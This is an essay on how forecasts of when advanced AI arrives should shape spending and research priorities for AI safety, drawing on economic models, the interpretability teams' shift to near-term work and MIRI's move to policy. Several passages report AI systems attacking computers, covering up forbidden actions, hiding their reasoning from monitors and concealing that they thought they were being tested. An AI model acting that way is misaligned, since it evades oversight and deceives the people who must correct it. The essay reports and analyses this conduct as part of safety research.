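A donor who decides to prepare for AI still has to choose whether to spend money this year or invest it. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens tested the common intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending.

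His model has one donor with a fixed amount of capital, who decides once every ten years how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If the donor has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, everyone survives and the donor can spend what is left on other good things. If not, everyone dies. The donor wants to survive with money left over, but each doubling of that money adds only a fixed amount of value.

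| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% of capital a year for ten years, then 1% to 2% |
| About 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for fifty years, then about 1% a year |

A nearer date raises the spending rate, but a lower rate can still mean more money in the end. If investments earn 5% a year, a fund grows about elevenfold in fifty years, so 1% of it then is more than twice as much as 5% of it today. The donor with a hundred-year timeline gives the problem no lower priority and is saving up for it.

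The spending rates also depend on what the money could do after AGI. In an earlier version, money left over after AGI had no value, so the donor spent much faster and in some cases spent everything. Shorter timelines still led to faster spending. Dickens thought this version made the question too easy, because a donor who can only buy safety research will buy a lot of it.

One unrealistic assumption is that money turns into research immediately, at any scale. A commenter who, like Wei Dai, thought AI safety was shorter of people than of money asked what would happen if the donor were allocating labour instead. Investing would then mean recruiting and training people. Dickens tested this with a field that had 1% of the labour it needed and could grow by 20% a year, with AGI expected around 2050. The best plan was to put all labour into building the field until 2050, then put about 30% of each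 decade's labour into research.

That plan accepts a 50% chance that AGI will arrive before anyone has done any research. It makes sense only because a field with a hundredth of the people it needs has little chance of success however hard it works, and twenty-five years of 20% annual growth would make it about 95 times as large. Dickens was not sure he had modelled this correctly. The plan also leaves out Ord's reasons for doing some research early, such as finding out whether the field is training the right people.

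### Should donors have spent more in 2022?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model and reaches a more urgent conclusion. It estimates that donors concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital on it each year, and that the right figure was at least 5% and sometimes as high as 35%.

In its simplest form, the model follows a stock of money, *M*, and a stock of research, *R*. If donors spend *x* a year and money grows at a rate *r*, then each year

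change in money = *rM* − *x*

change in research = *x*^η

The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer used 0.3 for research, so that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*l*(*R* − *R*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. *R*₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is around that point. When *R* is far below *R*₀, a little more research hardly helps. Near *R*₀ it helps a lot, and far above it there is little left to gain. The model weights the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

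The full version divides spending between research and influence over AI companies and governments. Influence has a half-life of about three years and becomes more expensive as other people compete for it. The table gives the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
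| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

An earlier AGI date raises the spending rate in every row. When AGI is further away, a harder problem calls for slower spending, because donors who are far below the steep part of the curve do better to save until they can reach it. But if AGI is eight years away, their savings have little time to grow, so they may as well spend, and a harder problem calls for faster spending.

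The benefit of choosing the right spending rate also shrinks when the date is further away. Cook and Corlouer compared their best schedule with spending a steady 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% if the median date was 2030 and by 12% if it was 2050. For a hard problem with a 2050 date, the gain was less than 2%, so a donor could choose the wrong rate and lose very little.

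The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In the model, donors' money grows by 20% a year at first, and more than half of the $32.3 billion counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication. Halving the starting money in the model cuts the chance of success from about 32% to 22%. The bankruptcy also showed that donors can lose the money they save, which is a reason to spend early that the model left out.

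The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on the model, thought its approach was largely right for someone who controlled all the money for AI safety. A donor who controls only part of it has to consider what the others will do, and should probably spend if they are saving too much, and vice versa. Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One affected the part of the model that covers what happens after a clear warning that AGI is near. Cook later called that part "subtly problematic" and said he had not recalculated it. Cook had told Trammell that the main results assumed no spending after a warning, so this mistake should not affect them.

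Another commenter suspected that donors who suddenly lowered their standards would get a reputation for extravagance, or that donors had already funded every project worth funding. In the model, good projects gradually become less good but never run out. If commenters were right about the shortage, a donor who wanted to spend 12% a year would first have had to pay people to create new projects.

Cook and Corlouer thought their model's largest weakness was that it ignores research by everyone else, especially on long timelines. That research is the main factor in Cotton-Barratt's direct model. If universities, governments and companies will do most of the work on a problem arriving in 2050 anyway, a donor's savings will add little to it, which strengthens the case for spending sooner in case the problem arrives early.

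### What should a whole society spend?

The economist Charles Jones (2025) considers how much a whole country should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, and that many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, as American government agencies do, and counts only people who are already alive. He finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk every year for ten years. In ten million simulations with other plausible numbers, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third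 of them.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. In the main case, the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million a life. But GDP per person is around $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000. The formula appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

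A higher risk would still justify large spending. With the units matched, a 5% risk justifies spending about 8% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies the original 15.8%. AI researchers in a survey Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His broad conclusion that countries spend too little may therefore be right, but it requires a higher risk than the 1% he assumed.

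Jones also varied the date. The table gives his results for a 1% risk, then results for a 10% risk with the units matched.

| Years until the danger | Jones, share of GDP a year | 10% risk, share of GDP a year | 10% risk, total in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 28% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10.2% | 6% | 1.2 |

In this model, a country should spend much more each year when the danger is nearer, mainly because it has fewer years in which to spend. The total it should spend changes little.

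That holds only for dangers that arrive while the people paying expect to be alive. Jones's representative American is 40 and will live another forty years, so a danger fifty years away would justify no spending. If people alive in fifty years counted as much as people alive now, apart from Jones's 1% annual discount, a 10% risk would justify spending about 3.6% of GDP a year. So whether a country should spend nothing or hundreds of billions of dollars a year on a fifty-year problem depends on whose lives it counts.

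Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also reached a high figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They found that even at a risk of about 1%, the lowest they took from AI experts, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid the danger. They assumed that AI would otherwise make the economy grow by 30% a year, so people would have an enormous amount to lose. Their figure is an upper limit on spending, because it measures what complete safety would be worth, not whether anyone can buy it at that price.

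### When the danger is spread over time

Dickens considers a donor who faces a single dangerous moment. Money spent thirty years beforehand does no more good than money spent one year beforehand, unless the danger arrives early and the later money comes too late. Early spending has a further advantage if the danger lasts for a while, because safety knowledge protects people for longer if they have it from the beginning.

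Suppose AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe within eighteen months, with the danger spread evenly, and a discovery would halve the danger in every month that follows. If researchers make the discovery at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls to 50%. If they make it after nine months, it falls only to about 65%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a period of this kind, in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in eighteen months if nobody slows it down. An AI company divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers, and a regulator can change the shares. Gan finds that the company should shift extra computing power from customers to safety mostly at the beginning, when customers also lose least because the models are weaker. This lowers the chance of catastrophe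 from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the size of the reductions is more informative than the probabilities themselves.

Earlier economic models found the opposite, that a society should devote more of its effort to safety as it gets richer. Gan traces part of the difference to an assumption about how long the danger lasts. In his model, the danger ends when AI reaches its final level, so safety knowledge gained late prevents little harm. He also assumes that progress in safety depends on the share of computing power that safety research gets, not the amount. If the amount mattered, waiting for more computing power would be more attractive.

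### What a nearer date changes

In Cotton-Barratt's direct model, the horizon matters only indirectly, by affecting the model's three quantities, each in a different way. The near-horizon view instead treats the horizon as decisive.

Work on a near problem is usually more relevant, because people know more about the problem. Others will also usually do less work on it before it arrives, which makes extra work more valuable. But a near problem isn't necessarily more probable than a distant one. The American election of 2076 will almost certainly take place, whereas an invasion of a particular country next year may be very unlikely. When someone's forecast for a problem moves from 2050 to 2030, AI-soon work becomes more valuable because an early arrival has become more likely.

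When people compare two different problems, the more distant one can easily receive less total work, which makes an extra researcher more useful there. Suppose 1,000 researchers will work on a five-year problem until it arrives, for a total of 5,000 researcher-years, and 20 will work on a fifty-year problem, for a total of 1,000. If the two are equally likely, equally harmful and equally uncertain in difficulty, an extra researcher is five times as likely to solve the distant one. The near problem is the better choice only if work on it today is more than five times as relevant. Research on a specific danger would meet that condition under Ord's guess that early research might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research, but recruiting or training probably would not, because they lose much less value when done far in advance.

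The value of effort on a problem also depends on how much harm the problem would do. Cotton-Barratt could leave harm out because he was comparing two dates for the same catastrophe. If the problems differ, effort on a distant one that would do a hundred times as much harm is worth a hundred times as much, before adjusting for timing and other factors. The near-horizon view does not account for this.

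Nearness also matters to donors because their money has less time to grow. In both Dickens's model and Cook and Corlouer's, this supports spending faster on a near problem, but it is not a reason to set aside less for a distant one.

None of these models contains a lead time. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a researcher-year has some value even a week before the deadline, unless the user sets its relevance to zero. Dickens's donor can turn money into finished research at once. Cook and Corlouer came closest, with a version in which research becomes harder to speed up as it advances because everything depends on a few central problems. The best plan in that version was to spend faster from the start. This result surprised them, and they left it for later work.

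## Should a near deadline displace slower research?

If the couple with the hedge hear that the road will arrive in two years, they will probably work harder to hide it, but they will put up a fence because a hedge takes seven years to grow. The near-horizon view explains the extra effort but not the switch from a hedge to a fence.

AI safety is a good field for testing the view because many people in it think their deadline is close. Anthropic's interpretability team and MIRI have both turned away from slow research and published their reasons.

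### Anthropic's interpretability team

Today's AI models are neural networks, made up of a huge number of simple units called neurons. A network learns its abilities through training, so even its makers do not know exactly how it reaches an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying what happens inside the network.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It tried to break networks into parts that people could understand, then describe how the parts produced a model's behaviour. In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards research it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does some basic science.

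Most of the reasons Lindsey puts first concern problems Anthropic already has. AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what was happening inside a model at the time. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

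Slow progress gave the team a second reason to change course, besides urgency. Lindsey reports that the old aim, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, has been difficult to achieve, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. The urgency depended little on forecasts, because the misbehaviour had already happened.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the quicker methods. A model's internal state at each step is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe this list in words, and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more information the description must contain.

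Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method was useful long before anyone could explain the whole network. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, and Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether an earlier Claude model knew it was being tested had influenced his thinking.

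### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI had a much longer head start, having begun work on making advanced AI safe around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in the dangers of AI. It made theoretical research its focus in 2013, then turned to a more engineering-heavy approach in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this approach had "largely failed", because neither he nor the co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

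In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced a new strategy in which policy and public communication would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). The aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood it far better. MIRI kept some technical research but doubted that the work would "have time to bear fruit" unless governments secured more time.

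The expected date of AGI influenced MIRI's decision, but disappointing research results came first. MIRI began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and impressive new models later made some of the staff still more pessimistic. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, including its own, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

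The alternative, policy work, had also become more attractive. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large new training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but everything else it knew of seemed even less likely to.

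MIRI responded to a nearer deadline by shifting money from research toward campaigning, without spending much more overall. Its yearly expenses were between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023, and it projected $5.6 million for 2024. The shift made its funding less certain, because MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had paid for its research would also pay for campaigning.

In a footnote to the announcement, Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was what MIRI could do best in the longer run. For at least a year or two, she wanted it to prioritize research on questions that regulators would soon face, such as how to measure whether a system is safe. Research can be done quickly, and MIRI could have replaced its slowest projects with quicker ones, as Anthropic later did.

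MIRI's experience suggests that an early start is not enough. But research had been its main activity for only about seven years when Soares gave his verdict, and it judged its results by whether they could prevent human extinction. A field with more people and a less demanding goal might have got further in the same time.

### The case for planning around an early date

People who expect advanced AI soon can make more specific plans. Forethought describes what the world would probably look like if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027. One of today's leading American companies would very likely have done it, governments would be using little more AI than they do now, and no binding international agreement would be in force. Someone preparing for that world knows which companies to talk to and which safety techniques they could use.

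By 2045, China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, other companies might have overtaken today's leaders, and AI might work differently. A detailed plan written now for that world would probably be wrong in many places, so Forethought thinks such plans are most valuable for early dates.

Many safety researchers work at or alongside the leading companies, which makes it easier to get their ideas used. Forethought expects this influence to fade as the field gets more crowded, and to fall further if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead.

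Slower strategies may produce nothing before an early deadline. A sixteen-year-old who becomes interested in AI safety in 2026 will be seventeen at the end of 2027, but twenty-five by 2035. A state legislative candidate who receives a donation now may need several elections to gain much influence over AI. Forethought cites both kinds of work as useful mainly on longer timelines.

Work done for a near deadline may still be useful if the deadline turns out to be later. One participant in the forum thread *Broad Timelines* expected most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful on longer ones, but thought work aimed at long timelines would carry over less well to short ones. The first claim seems right for skills, since a researcher who learns to investigate today's models will probably be better at investigating later ones. It is less certain for tools, because a monitor built for one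 kind of AI may not work on another.

### Three projects and an uncertain deadline

A small example shows how much the date should matter. Suppose a funder is considering three projects:

- A monitor that catches known kinds of misbehaviour takes 1 year.
- A test that reveals whether a model is lying takes 5 years.
- A full explanation of how neural networks work takes 15 years.

Each project helps only if it is finished before very powerful AI arrives. If finished in time, the lie test would do three times as much good as the monitor, and the full explanation ten times as much. The funder used to expect a fairly distant deadline but has since seen a new forecast.

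| Deadline arrives | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 10% | 30% |
| In 1 to 5 years | 30% | 50% |
| In 5 to 15 years | 35% | 15% |
| After 15 years | 25% | 5% |

The expected value of each project is

value if finished in time × chance that the deadline comes after it is finished

Under the old forecast, the deadline has a 60% chance (35% + 25%) of being more than five years away, so the lie test is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The new forecast lowers that chance to 20% and the test's value to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

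| Project | Value if in time | Expected value, old forecast | Expected value, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lie test | 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Full explanation | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A funder who can afford only one project should now choose the monitor, although the full explanation was the better choice before the new forecast.

Most funders can split their money among projects. If each doubling of a project's budget adds the same amount to its chance of success, and extra money cannot make it finish sooner, the best plan is to fund projects in proportion to their expected values.

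| Project | Share of budget, old forecast | Share of budget, new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 17% | 39% |
| Lie test | 35% | 33% |
| Full explanation | 48% | 28% |

The nearer deadline more than doubles the monitor's share of the money and cuts the full explanation's share by about two-fifths. The lie test's share hardly changes. The full explanation has only a 5% chance of being finished in time, but it gets more than a quarter of the money because it would do so much good.

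The monitor gets more money even though its expected value fell from 0.9 to 0.7. Its value fell because the deadline is now more likely to arrive before even a one-year project is finished, and it gets more money only because the other projects lost more value. If the funder could also spend money on an unrelated problem, such as malaria, the new forecast would be a reason to move some there, which is the opposite of what the near-horizon view implies.

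The example leaves out Cotton-Barratt's point that fewer other people will have time to help before an early deadline, which makes each piece of finished work more valuable. If that effect were strong enough, the funder should spend more on the problem overall. But it would raise the value only of projects that finish in time, so it would not strengthen the case for funding the full explanation when the deadline is three years away.

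The result also depends on which forecast the funder accepts. If very powerful AI means AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defined it, and the risk rises steadily between the dates its experts gave, there is about a 76% chance that the deadline is more than fifteen years away. The monitor would then get 9% of the money, the lie test 24% and the full explanation 67%. A funder who accepts this forecast has little reason to abandon slow research.

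### Postponing the deadline

MIRI's choice makes more sense if postponing the deadline counts as a fourth project. On the new forecast, if an international agreement delayed very powerful AI by ten years, the monitor and the lie test would be certain to finish in time, and the full explanation's chance of doing so would rise from 5% to 20%. The three projects together would be worth 6 instead of 1.8.

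The delay would therefore add 4.2, six times the expected value of the monitor. A campaign with more than a one-in-six chance of securing the delay would be worth more than any of the research projects. MIRI gave its own policy work a much lower chance than that, but it also thought its research had almost no chance of being finished in time.

Most of the benefit from a delay comes from slower research. If everyone had given up on the lie test and the full explanation, ten more years would only raise the value of the monitor from 0.7 to 1. People who campaign for a pause therefore have a strong reason to want the slow work to continue, because otherwise the world may know little more at the end of the pause than it did at the start.

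Soares and Yudkowsky would instead use the time to find ways to make people more intelligent. They think people are not yet capable enough to attempt alignment, and should do this first. It would presumably take decades, so their plan depends on a long delay even more than ordinary slow research does.

### How much can anyone do before 2027 ends?

Someone can believe that a very early deadline is likely and still not plan for it. The new forecast puts the chance of the deadline arriving within a year at 30%, but none of the three projects helps in that case, so the funder has to choose among them based on the 70% chance that it arrives later.

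Forethought describes a similar limit in its 2027 scenario. People concerned about AI safety would be fairly rich, partly because some have invested in AI companies, but probably could not spend most of the money effectively in time. There would also be little time to use capable AI for safety work before it became far more capable than people.

This limit matters less to experienced researchers because they can start at once. Forethought therefore recommends that they, rather than large donors, concentrate on the earliest dates.

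### What if the date slips?

A forecast that justifies dropping slow research may also be wrong. In 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI, but one of them expected it to take 52. If that person was right, a fifteen-year project started then would finish decades before AGI.

In the example, wrongly trusting the new forecast loses much more expected value than wrongly trusting the old one. If the funder switches to the monitor and the old forecast was right, the expected value is 0.9 instead of 2.5. If the funder keeps paying for the full explanation and the new forecast is right, the expected value is 0.5 instead of 0.7. A funder who can pick only one project should therefore choose the monitor only if they are more than about 90% sure of the new forecast.

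That threshold comes from numbers invented for the example. If a full explanation would do only three times as much good as the monitor, the monitor would be the better choice under either forecast. People who agree about the date may therefore still disagree about whether to continue slow research, because they differ on how much it would achieve.

Stopping can also do lasting damage. Suppose the funder cancels work on the full explanation today, and the deadline turns out to be eighteen years away. If the project had continued, it would have finished with three years to spare. If the funder restarts it after five years, it will finish two years too late, or later still if the original team has found other jobs. Keeping a few people on the project might not prevent the delay, but it would preserve what they know. Forethought makes the same general point, that people cannot always put off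 work for long timelines without a loss.

The research may also speed up while the deadline stays the same. Two months before Anthropic announced its change, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for understanding networks might be far better than he had feared.

Researchers had come to believe that networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If so, researchers would have to separate these concepts before they could study a network, usually by training a second model to imitate it in a form that people could read.

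Cammarata thinks the field misread this evidence. In the early image model that researchers studied most, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Engineers later made ordinary changes to the design of such models for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and in a version with those changes, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. That version was no larger and was trained on the same data. He concludes that researchers can often study the neurons directly.

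He calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing why a model broke into a computer. But it could change the calculation. If the full explanation needed 5 more years instead of 15, its chance of finishing in time on the new forecast would rise from 5% to 20%, and its expected value would be 2, nearly three times the monitor's. A slow project that is nearly finished should therefore compete with the fast ones, because its chance of finishing in time depends on how much time it still needs.

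An unfinished project may have some value too. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI researchers could take up whatever people leave incomplete, and that without this work people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This helps only if the unfinished work points in a useful direction, because an AI that builds on a mistake may repeat it much faster.

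Slow research can also serve problems with later deadlines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that not knowing how AI systems work makes it harder to judge whether they are, or may one day be, sentient and deserve rights. A full explanation of neural networks might help answer that question even if it came too late for the first dangerous systems, while a monitor that catches cyberattacks would not. The example assumed that late work has no value, which is too pessimistic for research of this kind.

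### One team and a whole field

No single organisation has to fund the whole range of projects. Anthropic can inspect the internals of its own models and has to investigate their misbehaviour now, so it makes sense for its researchers to do more of the urgent work than a university would. Nanda, Smith and colleagues also chose their new problems partly by asking what their team could do better than others.

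But if every team reasons this way separately, they may all make the same choice. Suppose ten equally funded teams see from the new forecast that the monitor has the highest expected value, and all switch to it. The field will then spend nothing on the full explanation, although the best division of its money would give that project 28%, which means three teams should have stayed on it. Before closing a slow project, a team therefore needs to know who else is still working on it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left much the same slow project within about a year of each other.

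## Can warning signs tell people when to start?

People who distrust every forecast can still plan to start when certain signs appear. The couple with the hedge might decide to plant as soon as they see surveyors beside the garden, so that they don't have to guess when the road will come. But if surveyors usually arrive two years before a road, the plan will fail, because the hedge takes seven years to grow.

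### Etzioni's canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground, because poisonous gas would affect the birds before it affected the miners. In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four canaries for AI in *MIT Technology Review*. He thought people could speculate about superintelligence endlessly, and that it was more useful to ask what would show that it was close. His signs were:

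1. AI works out for itself what it needs to learn. A teenager who wants to drive books lessons, notices that parking is the hard part and practises it. In 2020 engineers did all of this on the machine's behalf.
2. Cars drive themselves as well as people do, even in unusual situations, such as when someone in a wheelchair crosses the road.
3. AI does a doctor's whole job, including interviewing patients and consulting other doctors, instead of only reading scans.
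4. AI holds a real conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa did not know.

Etzioni did not count victories at games such as Go as warning signs, because he thought the engineers who set up the problem had done most of the work. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, because human-level AI would already exist by the time a machine passed it. Until a warning sign appeared, he thought Andrew Ng was right to compare the worry about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After one appeared, he expected people to have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI should never do.

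By late 2026, the warning sign for conversation has clearly appeared. Leading systems answer PhD-level science questions as well as experts do, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and almost a billion people use such systems in their daily lives.

The other three are harder to judge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, but it still works from people's instructions, so people choose most of the problems. AI passes medical licensing exams, which do not test whether it can interview a frightened patient. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas, and Etzioni had said limited services would not count.

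Etzioni wrote as if one warning sign would be enough reason to start. If so, people should have started in about 2023, when chatbots became good at conversation. Whether that left ample time depends on the forecast. 2023 was 27 years before the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, but only four years before the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

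An online reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, points out a tension in the proposal. Etzioni chose his canaries because they would show that human-level AI was close, yet he said people would have plenty of time afterwards. Both could be true if "close" meant ten years and the safeguards took five, but he didn't estimate either period. The reply compares his plan to funding a disease agency only after the first local outbreak. A commenter adds that early work could show which routes to human-level AI are safest, which is useful only while people can still choose a route.

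One advantage of Etzioni's canaries is that some safety work would get done before they appeared. *New article from Oren Etzioni* notes that nobody could put AI doctors or fully self-driving cars into use without first solving smaller versions of the safety problem. Those solutions might not carry over to more capable AI, however.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no sign would get people to agree that it was time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing.

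Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not want to look frightened when everyone else looks calm. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected plenty of smoke before human-level AI but no alarm, for roughly these reasons:

1. Every early sign has an innocent explanation. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.
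2. Experts judge how far away a technology is by how hard it seems to them today, and it can seem just as hard two years before success as fifty years before.
3. People outside the leading project know even less than its members do.
4. Therefore experts will still disagree shortly before human-level AI arrives, and anyone who waits for them to agree will start too late.

Two of his examples support the second step. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first such reaction.

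These stories show that leading experts can be badly wrong about their own work, but they don't show how often this happens. Yudkowsky picked them because the experts were wrong, and he accepts that many people who said "fifty years" were right. Fermi also estimated a 10% chance of a chain reaction, which was reason enough to prepare for one.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said AI would not score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles like Etzioni's trophy question. Within months a new method had come much closer to that score, and Yudkowsky suspected that the panellist was getting nervous. But a commenter on the reply to Etzioni reports that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, raised the best language-model score only from 63% to 71%. The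 panellist seems to have been right, so experts can sometimes rule things out over two years, even if they are reluctant to do so.

Events since 2017 support Yudkowsky's main prediction. AI has passed one milestone after another, and informed people's estimates of when the most important steps will happen still differ by more than twenty years. Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what they call the checkpoints argument, that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can do much harm. Steven Pinker made this argument most briefly when he suggested not building one. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people would have to recognise the checkpoint and then agree to stop there. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did.

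Yet governments and companies have acted without waiting for general agreement. Everyone in a building has to leave at once, so they all need to trust the alarm, but a single company can decide in advance what it will do if its own model passes a particular test, even if its critics don't accept the result. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against a single worldwide alarm than against many small ones.

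### Does gradual progress give notice?

Robin Hanson expects people to see problems coming because he expects AI to improve in many small steps. In his interview with AI Impacts, he contrasted two ways human-level AI might be two hundred years away.

In the first, a single breakthrough could bring it at any moment, with a 1-in-200 chance every year. The chance of it arriving within ten years is then

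1 − (199 ÷ 200)¹⁰ ≈ 5%

If a century passed without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the next ten years would still be 5%. Hanson agreed that people should prepare immediately in this case, because they would get no warning.

In the second, human-level AI needs a great many small advances. Some take longer than expected and others less, so the differences mostly cancel out. Hanson gave the example of a total that might be 10% longer or shorter than expected. Suppose AI needs *n* advances, one after another, each of which could come at any moment, and the average total is 200 years. The typical error (the standard deviation) is then

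200 ÷ √*n* years

The typical error is 200 years if human-level AI requires one advance, but 20 years, or 10% of the total, if it requires a hundred. With a hundred advances, human-level AI would almost certainly not arrive in the next decade, and people who had seen eighty of them would know that they had roughly forty years left.

Hanson had evidence that most progress comes in small steps. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive only a small part of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a larger step than usual, but he thought computing had seen similar steps for seventy years.

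His argument also needs people to know roughly how many steps are left. For this he relied on experienced AI researchers, who said in 2019 that they were not close. This is the weaker part, because knowing that the steps are small helps little if people are wrong about how many remain.

Gradual progress can also be fast. Bengio and colleagues report that in a year, the coding tasks AI could reliably complete went from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. If that length kept tripling every year, it would reach three hours in about twenty months. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and by Todd's count AI reached three hours by April 2026. If the two measures are comparable, someone who had chosen three-hour tasks as a deadline had about a quarter of the time the trend implied.

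Particular abilities have appeared faster still. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. Scores depend on the test set-up. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70% on the standard one, both far above the scores in March.

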